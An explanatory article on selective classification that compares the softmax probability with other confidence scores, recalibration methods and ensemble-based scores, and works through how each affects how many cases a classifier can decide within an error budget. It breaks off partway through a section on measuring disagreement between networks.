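# Deciding when to trust a classifier's output: alternatives to the softmax probability and their effect on how much can be automated

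## Letting a classifier decide some cases and not others

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might assign a photograph to a species, a scan to "benign" or "malignant", or an email to a department. Selective classification, also called classification with a reject option, uses the classifier's answer on some inputs and sends the rest to a person or to a slower and more expensive system. The operator automates fewer cases but gets fewer errors in those that stay automated. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes typical uses, such as a diagnostic model passing an unclear tumour image to a radiologist or a lender's model passing borderline loan applications to an analyst.

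The system chooses which cases to withhold using a confidence score, any number that comes with a prediction and lets the operator rank predictions from most to least trustworthy. If one of two equally accurate classifiers has a better confidence score, it can save people much more work.

### From a complaint to a decision

Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer complaints a week and wants software to route each one to billing, delivery or technical support. It has trained a text classifier on old complaints for which it knows the right department. A customer then writes, "You charged me the express rate for a parcel that came two weeks late."

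The classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Here the logits are 4.0 for billing, 2.0 for delivery and 1.0 for technical support. Logits can be any size and can be negative, so the classifier converts them into softmax probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. It exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_k is that class's logit. The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so billing gets 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.844, delivery 0.114 and technical support 0.042.

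Billing is the predicted class, and its probability of 0.844 is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard confidence score. The operator compares this score with a threshold, and the system uses the prediction without review if the score is at or above it. If the threshold is 0.90, the score is too low and a clerk reads the complaint. Another customer writes "I can't log in since the update". The logits are 0, 1.0 and 6.0, which give technical support a probability of 0.991, so the system forwards the message without review.

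The procedure can use any score that assigns one number to each prediction, so an operator can replace the MSP without changing the rest. It also works with language models and with decision models, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of generated text.

The automated share, or coverage, is the fraction of cases at or above the threshold. The accepted error rate, or selective risk, is the fraction of automated decisions that are wrong, so it excludes wrong predictions that a clerk catches. The error budget is the highest accepted error rate that the operator will tolerate, and the operator then looks for the largest automated share that stays within it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem, in which the operator fixes a minimum share and looks for the lowest error rate.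 A company with only two clerks to spare faces this second problem even if it has an error budget, because the clerks can review only so many cases and the rest must be automated.

### Ten predictions

To measure any of this, the operator needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training and used to recalibrate scores or choose a threshold. The table uses only ten cases to keep the arithmetic short, which is far too few for real use. The cases are sorted by MSP, and each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's score.

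| Prediction | MSP | Correct? | Automated share | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | yes | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.94 | no | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | 0.93 | yes | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.88 | yes | 60% | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.82 | yes | 70% | 1/7 = 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.75 | yes | 80% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.63 | no | 90% | 2/9 = 22.2% |
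| 10 | 0.52 | yes | 100% | 2/10 = 20% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among accepted cases changes with the share automated as the threshold moves. The error rate doesn't always rise as more cases are automated. A threshold of 0.90 automates five cases with one error, a rate of 20%, while a threshold of 0.75 automates eight with the same error, a rate of 12.5%. The lower threshold gives the lower error rate because the error ranks so high that both thresholds include it. With an error budget of 15%, the operator can automate 80% of the cases, but with a budget of 2%, only the top three. If predictions 4 and 10 swapped places, the operator could automate 80% with the 2% budget too.

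AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. For the ten cases, it is the average of the last column, 0.131. Part of that is due to the classifier's accuracy, because with two errors in ten cases, no ranking can bring the AURC to zero. The best ranking, which puts both errors last, gives 0.031. The difference of 0.100 is the excess AURC, the part due to imperfect ranking.

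The error AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in 10 of them, three involving wrong prediction 4 and seven involving wrong prediction 9, so the error AUROC is 10/16 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out that a higher error AUROC does not always go with a better curve, although the measure is tempting for comparing models because it ignores how accurate they are. An operator with a fixed budget should care about one point on the curve, which neither summary gives.

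Calibration is a different property, the agreement between predicted probability and observed frequency. If a classifier is calibrated, predictions given 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. With two bins of five predictions each, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.16. The lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.72 and the same accuracy, a gap of 0.08, so the ECE is 0.12. Halving every score in the table raises the ECE for the same two groups to 0.38 but doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the risk-coverage curve, the AURC and the error AUROC stay the same. If the operator halves the threshold too, the same cases are automated.

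### Why the ranking decides the share

Suppose the complaint classifier gets 920 of 1,000 complaints right and the error budget is 2% of automated cases. A perfect ranking puts all 920 correct predictions above the 80 wrong ones, so the operator can automate those 920 without error. Adding 18 wrong predictions brings the error rate to 1.9% (18 of 938). A 19th would push it just over 2% (19 of 939), so the operator can automate at most 938 complaints.

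Rabanser and Papernot give the general formula for the best possible accuracy on the automated cases. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a and the automated share is c, the best possible accuracy is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. With an error budget b, the largest share that can be automated is therefore a/(1 − b), which here is 0.92/0.98 = 0.939.

At the other extreme, if the confidence score is a random number, the top 100 complaints contain about 8% errors, as do the top 500 and all 1,000. No threshold brings the error rate down to 2%, so the company can automate nothing. The number of automated complaints falls from 938 to zero, even though the classifier and its accuracy are the same in both cases. By comparison, under a perfect ranking, improving accuracy from 92% to 95% raises the maximum share that can be automated from 93.9% to 96.9%.

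Real scores lie between these extremes. Rabanser and Papernot split the shortfall from the perfect ranking into five parts: noise in the labels, limits of the model, wrong ordering by the score, chance variation in a small evaluation set, and a remainder that includes poor optimisation and distribution shift. Distribution shift means that the cases met in use differ from those used to train the model or set the threshold. A better confidence score improves the ordering. Recalibration that only stretches or squeezes the scores mostly preserves the order, so it does little to increase the share of cases the classifier can decide.

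### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The perfect ranking is also a bit unfair as a standard, because some errors are impossible to foresee from the input. A customer who writes "My order was wrong, please sort it out" may have been charged the wrong amount or sent the wrong item, so two experienced clerks could reasonably route the message differently. This is data uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty in the literature), meaning that the input does not determine the label. Training on a thousand more such complaints would teach the classifier that they split about evenly between two departments, but not where to send the next one. More information about each case, such as the order record, does help.

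Suppose the company starts selling gift cards, and a customer complains that a new card shows a balance of zero. Any clerk would send this to billing, but the classifier's training data contained no gift cards, so its answer depends on incidental details of the wording. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and it arises when a model has seen too little relevant data. More training data fixes this, and a few hundred labelled gift-card complaints may be enough.

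Data uncertainty lowers the ceiling on automation for every possible score. Suppose that 840 of the 1,000 complaints are clear and the classifier gets them all right, while the other 160 are equally likely to belong to either of two departments and it gets 80 of them right. That is 920 correct, as before. The best possible score ranks the clear complaints above the ambiguous ones, but it can't predict which of the ambiguous ones the classifier got right. After the first 840, each additional complaint adds half an error on average, so automation reaches the 2% error limit after 35 more, with 17.5 expected errors in 875 cases. The ceiling therefore drops from 938 to 875.

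In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than this. Some apparent data uncertainty comes from careless labelling, such as when two clerks disagree because one was in a hurry. Rabanser and Papernot recommend fixing this with additional or repeated labels.

### From printed characters to deep networks

The reject option originated in work on machines that read cheques. C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on equipment that read numerals printed in magnetic ink. Worn printing and electrical noise corrupted the signal, and an unnoticed misreading usually did more harm than a rejected character. Chow's 1957 paper *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* derived the rule with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. The rule accepts the most probable character if its probability given the signal is high enough, and rejects otherwise.

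Chow returned to the trade-off in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The rule there accepts a case when the highest class probability is at least 1 − t, for a chosen t between 0 and 1. The error rate among accepted cases can then never exceed t, and is usually lower because most of them have a probability well above the threshold. Chow also showed that the error rate can be computed without labelled cases, from how many cases the system rejects as t falls. The cases newly rejected at each small decrease in t had an error probability of almost exactly t, so adding up their expected errors gives the total. These results require the true class probabilities, which a network's softmax probabilities only estimate. Chow assumed that the engineer knows the statistics of the noise, but conceded that a realistic estimate of them is usually hard to get.

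Researchers in character recognition continued to study classifiers that decide only some cases. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed a test of handprinted digits for which more than 25 organisations submitted confidence values along with their answers. Garris and Wilson, also at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared two methods that are still in use in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*. One sets a threshold on a neural network's highest output, and the other trains a second network to accept or reject the first one's answers.

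El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the current name and focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage. Their assumptions are nearly the reverse of Chow's. The labels contain no noise, and the learner has only a finite training sample. If the system must never err, the best rule is to accept an input only when every classifier that fits the training data gives the same answer. They note that the common practice of thresholding a soft score does not produce this rule. They also show that, even for simple linear classifiers, guaranteeing zero errors requires rejecting every input under some distributions. Chow's setting includes only data uncertainty and theirs only model uncertainty, but a working classifier faces both, and neither result establishes which score to use for it.

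Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks. They took an already trained network and used the MSP (which they call softmax response) as the score, relying on it only to rank predictions by how likely they were to be right. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their network was right 93.5% of the time. With errors limited to 2% of the automated images, it automated 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. A perfect ranking would have allowed it to automate 95%. Part of the gap arises because they chose the threshold to keep errors within the limit with 99.9% probability. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a network that was right on roughly three quarters of the images could automate only 26% of them at the same limit, while a perfect ranking would have allowed about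 three quarters.

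## The softmax probability and what recalibration changes

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the MSP only to rank predictions. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.90 because one error in ten seems tolerable also needs the MSP to be accurate as a probability. Recalibration can correct the probability, but it usually does little to improve the ranking.

### Why the MSP is a sensible first score

Chow's rule accepts cases in order of the true probability that the prediction is correct, which is the best possible ranking. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) would give the same ranking if the softmax probabilities were the true class probabilities. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) therefore treats the MSP as the natural baseline.

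Standard training pulls the softmax probabilities towards the true ones. For each training example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Suppose 70 of 100 almost identical complaints belong to billing and 30 to delivery. If the network can't tell them apart, the total loss is lowest when it gives billing a probability of 0.70.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on image, text and speech tasks. Correct predictions tended to have a higher MSP than wrong predictions or inputs from outside the training distribution. The paper offered the MSP as a baseline for later research, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to surpass.

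### How the MSP misleads

The loss that moves probabilities towards the truth can also make them too high. A large network can memorize its training examples, including the incidental details that separate those 70 complaints from the other 30. Once it classifies all 100 correctly, it can lower the loss further just by making its logits larger. The complaint about the express rate had logits of 4, 2 and 1, which gave billing a probability of 0.844 and a loss of 0.170. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 0.980 and cuts the loss to 0.021, but the predicted class is the same and the network has learned nothing new about complaints. According to Cattelan and Silva, Wei and colleagues observed in 2022 that logits do tend to grow this way during training.

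Poor calibration was a fairly recent problem in neural networks when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew attention to it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A 2005 study had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in a hundred classes. They were surprised to find that modern networks were more accurate but no longer well calibrated.

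A second fault is in the softmax formula, which makes the probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". Suppose someone sends a job application to the complaints address, and the logits are −1, −3 and −4. Each is five lower than for the complaint about the express rate, which might indicate that no department fits. But the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so billing again gets 0.844. An even split between the departments would at least signal doubt, but Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the softmax rarely produces one for unfamiliar inputs, because small changes in the logits can change the probabilities a lot.

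Confidence can rise as an input moves further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two almost always grows without limit and the MSP approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives an MSP of 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

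Real inputs can't always be that far from the training data, since a pixel has a maximum brightness. For images, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that enforces low confidence far from the data and barely affects accuracy on the original task. Their result is compatible with Hendrycks and Gimpel's, because unfamiliar inputs can have a lower MSP on average while some of them still score near one. An operator with a threshold of 0.90 will automate those.

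### What a calibrated 0.9 means

A calibrated score of 0.9 means that the classifier is right on 90% of the cases with that score, but its accuracy can vary widely within that group. Suppose 100 complaints get a score of 0.9. Half are short and plain, and the classifier gets 98% of them right. The other half mention two problems each, and it gets 82% of them right. The average is 90%, so the score is calibrated, but the operator can't use it to automate the plain complaints and send the others to a clerk.

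A classifier that is right 92% of the time could give every complaint a score of 0.92. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but because the scores would all be the same, the operator would have to automate every complaint or none.

Calibration is still useful for planning. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the automated cases equals their expected accuracy, so the operator can estimate their error rate in a new batch before anyone has labelled it. This holds only while new cases resemble those in the calibration set, so scores calibrated on ordinary complaints may not be calibrated for job applications.

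### Other scores from the same logits

The MSP uses only one number from the output, while several other scores use more. The table gives these scores for the complaint about the express rate and for the job application, with signs chosen so that a higher score always means more confidence.

| Score | Calculation | Complaint (4, 2, 1) | Job application (−1, −3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | highest probability | 0.844 | 0.844 |
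| Softmax margin | highest probability minus second highest | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Negative entropy | Σ p_k log p_k | −0.524 | −0.524 |
| Logit margin | highest logit minus second highest | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum logit | highest logit | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Negative energy | log Σ exp(z_k) | 4.17 | −0.83 |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. When one class dominates, energy is close to the negative of the maximum logit.

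With two classes, the first four scores all rise with the gap between the two logits, so they rank cases identically. With three or more classes, they can disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same MSP as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The margin is larger for the second set (0.4 against 0.2) because the runner-up is further behind. But entropy is lower, which indicates more confidence, for the first set (0.67 against 0.95) because one class has zero probability. Whether margin or entropy works better depends on whether errors occur mostly when one other class is close behind or when the probability is spread over several classes, and that differs between classifiers.

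Only the maximum logit and the energy separate the complaint from the job application, because they keep the overall level of the logits. That level isn't very reliable, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit of an example leaves its loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't keep the level comparable across inputs.

The earliest practical use of such a score that Cattelan and Silva found was in a 1990 system for reading handwritten postal codes, which used the logit margin.

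### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration takes a trained classifier and adjusts its scores to match the accuracy observed on a calibration set. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the MSP and a temperature below 1 raises it. At T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and billing's probability falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the classifier's accuracy don't change.

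*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes how to fit T, following Guo and colleagues. The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest total loss on the calibration set, using the same −log p loss as in training. In a two-class problem where every case has a logit gap of 3, the MSP is always 0.95. If only 82% of the predictions are correct, the loss is lowest when the MSP is 0.82, which requires a temperature of about 2. The overconfidence shows up on the calibration set because the network has not memorised those cases.

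Isotonic regression fits a step function to the observed results without assuming a formula. The function never decreases as the score rises, and it has the smallest squared error of any function that meets this condition. The procedure sorts the cases by score and gives each a value of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Whenever a group of cases has a higher average than the group scored just above it, the procedure merges the two.

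For the ten predictions tabulated earlier, isotonic regression produces three steps. The two predictions with the lowest MSPs, one right and one wrong, get 0.5. The next five, with MSPs from 0.75 to 0.94, get 0.8 because four are correct. The top three are all correct and get 1.0, but that value is unreliable because it rests on only three cases. Isotonic regression can correct distortions of many shapes, but it needs far more data than temperature scaling, which fits one number.

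### The same trade-off, a different share at 0.9

Halving every score in the earlier table did not change the risk-coverage curve, so the share of cases that fits the error budget stayed the same. Any recalibration that replaces each score s with φ(s), where φ is strictly increasing, also leaves the curve unchanged. Because s is at least t exactly when φ(s) is at least φ(t), moving the threshold from t to φ(t) accepts the same cases.

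Recalibration changes the share of cases automated at a fixed cut-off. In a two-class problem, a logit gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, so a system with a cut-off of 0.9 automates the case. At a temperature of 2, the probability is 0.82, and the system no longer automates it. To automate the same cases as before, the operator would have to lower the cut-off to 0.75.

If a company recalibrates an overconfident classifier but keeps its old cut-off, it automates fewer cases and normally gets a smaller share of them wrong. It could have had the same result by raising the cut-off instead, although recalibration may look like a safety measure that sacrifices automation. Similarly, if a buyer compares two classifiers at a cut-off of 0.9, the more overconfident one may automate more cases even if it is no better at ranking them by how likely its answers are to be correct.

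Isotonic regression is a partial exception, because it can give different scores the same value. In the example, five predictions now tie at 0.8, so the operator can automate three, eight or ten cases but no longer five or six. Using the original MSP to break ties restores the lost options. Rabanser and Papernot warn against histogram binning because it also creates ties, giving every score within an interval the same value. They also advise against vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately, and cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both methods consistently lowered the error AUROC. Rabanser's thesis had recommended vector scaling to improve the ranking, so readers may find conflicting advice.

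### When temperature changes the ranking

With more than two classes, temperature scaling isn't strictly monotone in the MSP. Let g_j be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class j. The MSP at temperature T is

1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−g_j / T))

and the temperature affects how much the more distant classes contribute to the sum. Take two cases from a three-class problem. Case A has gaps of 2 and some very large number, so it has one rival. Case B has gaps of 2.5 and 2.5, so it has two rivals that are slightly further away. At T = 1, A scores 0.881 and B scores 0.859, because B's two rivals together outweigh A's one. At T = 0.5, A scores 0.982 and B scores 0.987. A low temperature makes the closest rival count for more, and A's is closer. The two cases change places at a temperature of about 0.72.

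Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps matter little, because a given pair changes order only at isolated temperatures and only if the logits are finely tuned. This seems to understate the effect, since A and B stay swapped at every temperature below the one where they cross. The effect on the whole ranking depends on how many pairs cross between a temperature of 1 and the chosen T. With a thousand classes that could be many pairs, and the number can only be found by measuring it.

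### What closes the gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot's decomposition helps to locate what recalibration leaves undone. They define the gap Δ(c) as the best possible accuracy at automated share c minus the actual accuracy at that share, and they bound the measured gap by the sum of the five parts listed earlier:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

The first term is the average chance that even an ideal classifier would be wrong on the accepted cases. The term ε_approx measures how far the actual classifier falls short of the ideal one on those cases. The term ε_rank is the average true probability of being correct on the cases the system should have accepted, minus the same average for the cases it did accept. The term ε_stat is chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluation cases, and ε_misc is the remainder.

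The earlier example had 840 clear complaints, all classified correctly, and 160 ambiguous ones, each with a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the system automates 840 complaints, but the score ranks 40 ambiguous ones above 40 clear ones. The accepted cases then have an expected accuracy of 820/840, or 97.6%, instead of 100%. The gap and ε_rank are both 2.4 percentage points. ε_Bayes is also 2.4 points, because 40 of the accepted complaints are ambiguous, so the two terms add up to twice the gap. Since the terms can overlap and their sum is only an upper bound, an operator can use them as a checklist of causes but can't read them as shares of the gap.

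Rabanser and Papernot tested which methods reduce the gap on CIFAR-100, using a small convolutional network (CNN) and two larger networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. They compared the plain MSP with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which changes how the network learns so that it can abstain), and an ensemble that averages five separately trained networks. The table shows the excess AURC (the gap averaged over all automated shares), followed by the ECE, both from Rabanser's thesis. Lower is better for both.

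| Method | Small CNN | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

The difference is clearest for the small CNN. Temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but left the gap almost unchanged. The ensemble had a higher calibration error, 0.019, but closed about a quarter of the gap. Self-adaptive training barely improved calibration, yet it improved the ranking more than temperature scaling did.

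Part of the ensemble's advantage may come from higher accuracy rather than better ordering. Galil and colleagues showed in 2023 that excess AURC is sensitive to a classifier's accuracy, and five averaged networks are usually more accurate than one. The choice of network mattered more than any of the methods. With the plain MSP, moving from the small CNN to ResNet-18 reduced the gap from 0.086 to 0.033.

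Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the MSP leaves useful information unused, by training a second, small network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from the ResNet's internal features. On CIFAR-10, this network barely improved on the MSP's error predictions as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it predicted errors much better than both the plain and the temperature-scaled MSP, so the ResNet's features contained information about errors that its final probabilities didn't reflect. The network did little better than self-adaptive training or the ensemble.

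### Normalising the logits

Cattelan and Silva got much larger improvements from the logits alone. They tested 84 pretrained classifiers on ImageNet over ten random splits, each with 5,000 labelled images to tune the scores and 45,000 to evaluate them. They looked closely at EfficientNet-V2-XL, which is accurate but whose MSP had the worst error AUROC of all the models in an earlier benchmark, and at VGG16, which is less accurate but whose MSP already ranks its predictions well. The table gives the error AUROC (higher is better).

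| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.773 | 0.866 |
| Softmax margin | 0.799 | 0.860 |
| Negative entropy | 0.689 | 0.856 |
| Logit margin | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| Maximum logit | 0.635 | 0.788 |
| MSP, T chosen for lowest loss | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| MSP, T chosen for lowest AURC | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Maximum logit after normalisation | 0.874 | 0.855 |

Temperature can change the ranking a lot. The change was largest when Cattelan and Silva chose T to minimise the AURC directly. The best values of T were generally below 1, but calibrating an overconfident classifier requires T above 1, so the same temperature can't serve both ranking and calibration.

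The best score for EfficientNet-V2-XL doesn't use the softmax at all. It subtracts the mean μ from the logits, divides them by their p-norm, and takes the largest result:

score = max_k (z_k − μ) / ‖z − μ‖_p, where ‖v‖_p = (Σ_j |v_j|^p)^(1/p)

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes gives a photograph of a zebra a logit of 7 for "zebra", 4 for the runner-up and 0 for the other 998 classes. It gives a photograph of a husky 10 for "husky", 9 for "malamute" and 0 for the rest. The husky prediction is riskier because "malamute" is a close rival, yet its MSP is 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the zebra. Each logit of 0 adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, so the 998 irrelevant classes together receive 46% of the probability for the zebra photograph.

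The maximum logit also ranks the two images in the wrong order, with 7 for the zebra and 10 for the husky, because the husky's logits are larger overall. Normalisation fixes both problems. With p = 5, a logit near zero adds almost nothing to the norm, since it is raised to the fifth power instead of exponentiated, and dividing by the norm removes the difference in overall size. The zebra then scores 0.988 and the husky 0.911. Subtracting the mean before normalising ensures that the logits of irrelevant classes are near zero. In most of the 84 classifiers they already were, but a few classifiers improved considerably with this step.

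A low temperature has a similar effect. At T = 0.5, the MSP is 0.997 for the zebra and 0.88 for the husky. Cattelan and Silva show that the MSP at temperature T ranks cases exactly as the p-norm method would with p = 1/T, if that method used exp(z) in place of z and did not subtract the mean. As T approaches zero, the ranking approaches that of the logit margin, which uses only the top two classes. These relationships explain why the three methods gave EfficientNet-V2-XL such similar gains.

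Cattelan and Silva expected normalisation to work by correcting overconfidence, but in their experiments the classifiers that improved most were underconfident, with too much probability spread over unlikely classes. They suspect that this underconfidence comes from training techniques that soften the labels, but they haven't established the cause. One such technique is label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability. If they are right, this may also explain why temperature had so little effect for Rabanser and Papernot, who trained their baseline networks on ordinary labels and with far fewer classes.

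With the MSP, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate on accepted images was at least 5% at every automated share, so no threshold could meet a 2% error budget. After tuning improved the ranking, the same network could automate 55.3% of the images at that budget.

Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably, but for the other 26 no method beat the MSP by a worthwhile margin. Normalisation made VGG16 slightly worse. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend comparing the two scores on held-out data and keeping the MSP unless the normalised score does better. The comparison requires trying only a few whole numbers for p, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough for near-optimal results on ImageNet. The normalised score isn't a probability, but an operator who needs one can apply isotonic regression to the score.

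The improvement also makes it easier to choose a classifier. With the MSP, some of the more accurate networks ranked their predictions so badly that a less accurate one was the better choice for selective classification. After Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores, ordering the 84 classifiers by AURC gave almost the same list as ordering them by accuracy.

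## Combining several models or several runs of one model

Every score so far comes from one pass of the input through one network. The logits show how that network divides its confidence among the classes, but not whether an equally good network, trained from a different starting point, would have chosen another class. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, can show this, and in Rabanser and Papernot's tests it improved the ranking far more than temperature scaling did. Other methods produce several predictions with less computation, and the predictions can be used for more than averaging.

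### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the standard method, which is to train several networks of the same design, five by default, on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order. This is enough to make the networks differ because the training loss has many separate low points, and each run settles near one of them. Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse.

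Each new input goes through all five networks. The system averages the five softmax probabilities for each class, predicts the class with the highest average, and uses that average as the confidence score. The threshold works as it does for the MSP. Five networks need five times as much training, storage and computation as one, although they can train and run in parallel.

On ImageNet, one network got 22.2% of the images wrong, two combined got 20.5%, five got 19.1% and ten got 18.7%. Adding a second network gave about half of the improvement that ten achieved.

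### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed how to get varied predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network T times, with different units set to zero each time. The system averages the T softmax outputs and uses the highest average class probability as the confidence score. This works without retraining for any network trained with dropout. The operator trains and stores only one network but must run it T times per case.

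Gal and Ghahramani justify their use of dropout in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over the sets of weights that are plausible given the training data, and predicts by averaging over it. They proved that training with dropout approximates this procedure for a type of model called a deep Gaussian process. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, because engineers often fix the dropout rate without tuning it on the data, and a sensible approximation to the Bayesian distribution has to depend on the data.

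"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on networks trained to read handwritten digits, using a test set that mixed digits with images of letters. Monte Carlo dropout gave some letters a high confidence, so even its most confident predictions included many errors. The deep ensemble gave letters a high confidence much less often.

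### Checkpoints from one training run

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, used the intermediate copies of a network, called checkpoints, that engineers often save during training anyway. Each checkpoint classifies the new input, and the method records whether its answer differs from the final network's. Let a_t be 1 if checkpoint t gives a different class and 0 if it gives the same one. With T checkpoints, the version in Rabanser's thesis computes

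g = Σ_t (t/T)^k · a_t

A low g means a stable prediction, so the confidence score is −g. The weight (t/T)^k makes later disagreements count for more, because networks tend to reach their final prediction early in training when a case is easy. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, a complaint on which only the first three checkpoints disagree with the final network has a g of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. A complaint on which only the ninth disagrees has a g of 0.81, so its prediction is ranked less trustworthy.

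The final network makes every prediction, so this method can change the ranking of cases but not the overall accuracy. Values of k from 1 to 3 worked best. Between 25 and 50 checkpoints gave good results over the whole risk-coverage curve, and ten were enough when the system rejected no more than 30% to 50% of cases. The checkpoints provide less information if training converges so quickly that they are nearly identical. The method also gives the same score to every case on which all checkpoints agree, so an operator with a very strict error limit needs a second score to choose among those cases.

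| Method | Networks trained | Copies stored | Passes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | T |
| Checkpoints | 1 | 10 to 50 | 10 to 50 |

### Measuring disagreement

Suppose five networks sort complaints into two departments, billing and delivery. For one complaint, all five give billing a probability of 0.7. For another, they give it 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 0.03. The average is 0.7 in both cases, so the usual ensemble score is the same for both complaints.

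Other scores can. Write p_m for the probabilities from network m, p̄ for their average over M networks, and H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k for the entropy, which here has the sign that makes a higher value mean more uncertainty. The entropy of the average, H(p̄), measures the total uncertainty. The mean entropy, (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), measures how unsure the networks are individually. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

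I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

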